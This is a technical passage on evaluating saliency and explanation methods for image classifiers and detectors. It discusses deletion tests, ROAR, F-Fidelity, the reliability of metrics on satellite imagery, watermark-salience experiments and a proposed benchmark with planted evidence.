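D-RISE blacks out parts of the image and records how the detector's output changes. The deletion test usually does much the same, so it tends to give higher scores to methods that work this way.

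Part of the lead that D-CLOSE and D-RISE have over G-CAME could come from the deletion test's similarity to their own masking. Suppose a detector has learned to treat dark patches on a road as holes. Blacking out one patch of road lowers its confidence in a nearby car by 0.30, but replacing the patch with different tarmac changes nothing. D-RISE gives the patch a high score, and the deletion test appears to confirm that score by blacking out the same patch. A gradient-based map that gives the patch a low score does worse on the test, although the ordinary tarmac had no influence. An examiner can reduce this problem by filling the deleted areas with something the method did not use.

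Deleting parts of an image also makes it unfamiliar to the model, which may be the only reason confidence falls. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that an ordinary removal test sometimes rates random explanations above ones that match the known evidence.

An earlier remedy, ROAR, removes the pixels that an explanation marks as important from the training images and retrains the model on the altered images. Retraining makes such images familiar to the model, but the shape of the removed area can itself reveal the class. If an explanation always marks the outline of a bird, the retrained model can recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. ROAR also requires training a new model for every explanation method.

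### Training a model to expect missing pixels

F-Fidelity avoids the leak by fine-tuning one copy of the model on randomly masked images, without using any explanation:

1. Remove a random selection of pixels or patches from the training images, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each image, and fine-tune the model on the results.
2. Take the $s$ pixels that an explanation ranks highest in a test image.
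3. Remove a random part of these pixels, never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole image, and record whether the fine-tuned model still gives the right class. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Do the same with the pixels outside the top $s$.

If an image has 10,000 pixels and $\beta$ is 10%, no copy loses more than 1,000. An explanation might mark 4,000 pixels, and removing half of them would take away 2,000. The cap lowers this to 1,000, so the damage stays within the range the model saw during fine-tuning. With $T$ for the test set, $f$ for the fine-tuned model and $\chi(x)$ for a randomly reduced image, the score for the marked pixels is

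$$\mathrm{FFid}^{+} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x)=y\big) - P\big(f(\chi(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

The first term is 1 if the model is right about the full image and 0 if it is wrong. The second is the probability that the model is right after the removal. A good explanation gives a high score when the marked pixels are removed and a low score when the unmarked pixels are removed.

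To test the measure, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct ranking they knew. They took maps from SmoothGrad Squared and Grad-CAM, two gradient-based methods, and made six versions of each, with between 0% and 100% random noise. More noise should make an explanation worse. The table shows how well four tests recovered this order when they removed the most important pixels from images classified by a ResNet. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

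| Images and original map | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial random removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, ordinary removal ranked the maps almost backwards, rating noisier ones as better. F-Fidelity did much better, though still imperfectly. In the other three rows, partial random removal did as well as F-Fidelity without fine-tuning, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing fewer pixels at a time. When the least important pixels were removed instead, all four tests recovered the correct order in every row. Reversing the order of deletion is therefore an easy check that requires no retraining.

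The score can also help estimate how much of an image matters. Once the marked area is large enough, the cap fixes the number of pixels the test removes. If the area then grows beyond the influential pixels, the test removes more pixels that matter less, and the score drops. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for explanations based on exact Shapley values, assuming that pixels fall into distinct tiers of influence. In principle, the score could distinguish a decision that depends on the whole road from one that depends on a single sign.

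F-Fidelity measures a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may rely on different evidence from the original. Someone who can reach a model only through a web interface cannot fine-tune it, and so cannot use F-Fidelity. The noise experiment tests whether a measure detects added noise, but it does not show that the original Grad-CAM maps were right. The image experiments used classifiers, so how well the method works on detectors is still unknown.

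### When the label covers the whole image

Measures of location become almost meaningless when a class has no distinct object. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied this with satellite and aerial images labelled by land cover, such as forest or farmland. If forest fills the picture, every pixel lies inside the labelled area, so even a random map gets a perfect score.

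One study tested ten measures of explanation quality on three datasets, using explanations from Occlusion (which slides a blank square over the image), LIME, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the related method DeepLIFT. The researchers added disturbances to the images and the models. A reliable measure's score should stay steady if the disturbance is too weak to change the prediction, and change if the prediction changes. They combined several of these checks into a reliability score with a maximum of 1.

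| What the two measures in each group test | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Whether the map stays stable when the image changes slightly | 0.79 and 0.68 |
| Whether the map changes with random weights or another class | 0.68 and 0.60 |
| Whether the map is simple | 0.63 and 0.57 |
| Whether removing high-scoring areas changes the output | 0.60 and 0.56 |
| Whether the map overlaps the labelled area | 0.52 and 0.51 |

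Location ranked last among the measures, and its scores barely separated the explanation methods from random maps. On BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images from ten European countries, the share of top-ranked pixels inside the labelled area was 0.48 to 0.50 for the five methods and 0.47 for random maps. On a set of images from China, LRP scored 0.43, below the 0.45 for random maps. A removal-based measure separated the methods from random maps much better on BigEarthNet, with scores of 0.61 to 0.73 for the methods and 0.39 for random maps.

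However, reliability in this sense mostly means consistency. Random maps scored best on two of the three datasets on one of the stability measures at the top of the table, because a map unrelated to the image changes little, on average, when the image changes.

Measures of simplicity can also penalise a correct explanation. For one picture of a forest, Occlusion marked the trees evenly across the whole image, while LRP marked a small area. The sparseness score, which rises as a map becomes more concentrated, was 0.08 for Occlusion and 0.47 for LRP, but Klotz and colleagues consider LRP's map misleading. Nguyen and colleagues use a measure that also rewards concentration, dividing a map's highest score by its average. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, D-CLOSE scored 26.13 and D-RISE scored 5.91. A faithful map of a decision that depended on a wet road would score poorly on both measures, because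 the road covers much of the picture.

Removal tests are also problematic for such images. In one aerial picture, placing a black square over part of a field raised the classifier's probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The rest of the field still provided plenty of evidence, and black may have been an unusual input. Choosing a fill value is harder for multispectral images, since zero has no physical meaning in a thermal band.

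One removal test on BigEarthNet was most reliable, at 0.75, when it removed the least important areas first and filled the gaps with average values. Removing the most important areas first gave a reliability of 0.64 with the same fill and 0.61 with black. In the noise experiment on ordinary photographs, removing unimportant pixels was also the safer choice.

### Attributions that follow conspicuous marks

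Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a heat map that highlights a watermark is evidence that the model relies on it. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In another, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks.

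The networks from the first group learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermark and class, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both test sets.

If heat maps reflect what a network learned, the watermark should get a higher score in networks trained with an informative watermark than in the other two groups. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. In all three groups, this ratio was about 1 for test images without a watermark and about 2 for those with one. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced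 during training explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

An edge-detection filter, which uses no information from the network, also marked the watermark. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance, although the pictures were the same. The maps evidently depended heavily on brightness and contrast.

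A watermark may, however, affect an output without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks were slightly less accurate when one appeared, with an AUC of 0.87 on the balanced images compared with 0.90 on clean ones. A network trained on the balanced version may also detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. An explanation that marks the watermark would then be faithful, because it shows what the model relies on. But an engineer who took this as proof that the network had learned a shortcut would still be wrong in two of the three groups.

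The result also affects how to read the case of the horse photographs with a source tag. The heat map only helped the researchers decide where to look, and the convincing evidence came from removing the tag and from adding it to a photograph of a car.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images, so it is relevant to fog and dim light. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, and networks trained on them learned to rely on brightness. The networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Most of the explanation methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Only Deconvolution, an older method, showed a different pattern for the networks that had learned to rely on brightness.

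The study tested one standard type of convolutional network and five methods that all need access to the network's internals. The results therefore do not show whether D-RISE or LIME has the same weakness. Masking methods at least measure a change in the output, but a conspicuous mark could still affect an unfamiliar, half-masked image more than it affects the original.

### A test with planted evidence

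The most direct solution is to create a case in which the right answer is known. Petsiuk and colleagues did this when they placed coloured markers at the corners of boxes around fire hydrants and stop signs. A fairer comparison for models built on object detection would place the evidence outside every box, make it inconspicuous, and count how often each method finds it:

1. Choose a small patch of texture, such as slightly coarser gravel, and match its brightness and contrast to the surroundings. Paste it into street photographs where no labelled box covers it.
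2. Train one detector on images in which the patch appears in 80% of the scenes with a bus and 20% of the others. Train a second with the patch in half of both, and a third without it.
3. On new photographs, compare each detector's output with and without the patch. Keep the images in which the patch clearly changes the first detector's confidence in a bus and leaves the second's almost unchanged.
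4. Run every explanation method on these images for both detectors, and record how often the patch ranks above other areas of the same size.

The third step matters most, because a detector may ignore a planted cue. Faster R-CNN classifies a region from pooled features, which contain little information about distant parts of the image, so it may be unable to use a patch far from the bus. The check also avoids the main weakness of deletion tests, because removing the patch restores an ordinary photograph and the first two detectors were trained on images both with and without it.

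Comparing the detectors guards against methods that just mark whatever stands out in an image. Suppose two methods each explain 100 images, and the table counts how often each method's highest point falls on the patch.

| | Detector that relies on the patch | Detector that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 60 |
| Method B | 45 | 2 |

Method A finds the patch more often than Method B, but it marks the patch almost as often when the patch is irrelevant. Method B misses more than half the cases, but its marks are much better evidence that the detector uses the patch. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks with obvious planted cues can make methods look better than they are, and call for cues that blend into the background.

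Predictably, a list of detected objects would miss the patch every time, and G-CAME would miss it once it was more than a few widths of the Gaussian mask away from the bus. D-RISE could find it, although a patch much smaller than a mask cell would appear only as part of a larger blur. An experimenter could move the patch away from the box in stages and measure the distance at which each method stops finding it. The same design works for a steering regressor if the patch accompanies left turns, but the explanation should then also get the direction right.

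Fog and dim light require a different version of the test because they have no specific location for a heat map to highlight. An experimenter could darken most of the training scenes that contain a bus, confirm that brightening a test image lowers the detector's confidence in the bus, and then ask people to name the cause from the explanation alone. A counterfactual image could reveal the cause by being brighter than the original.
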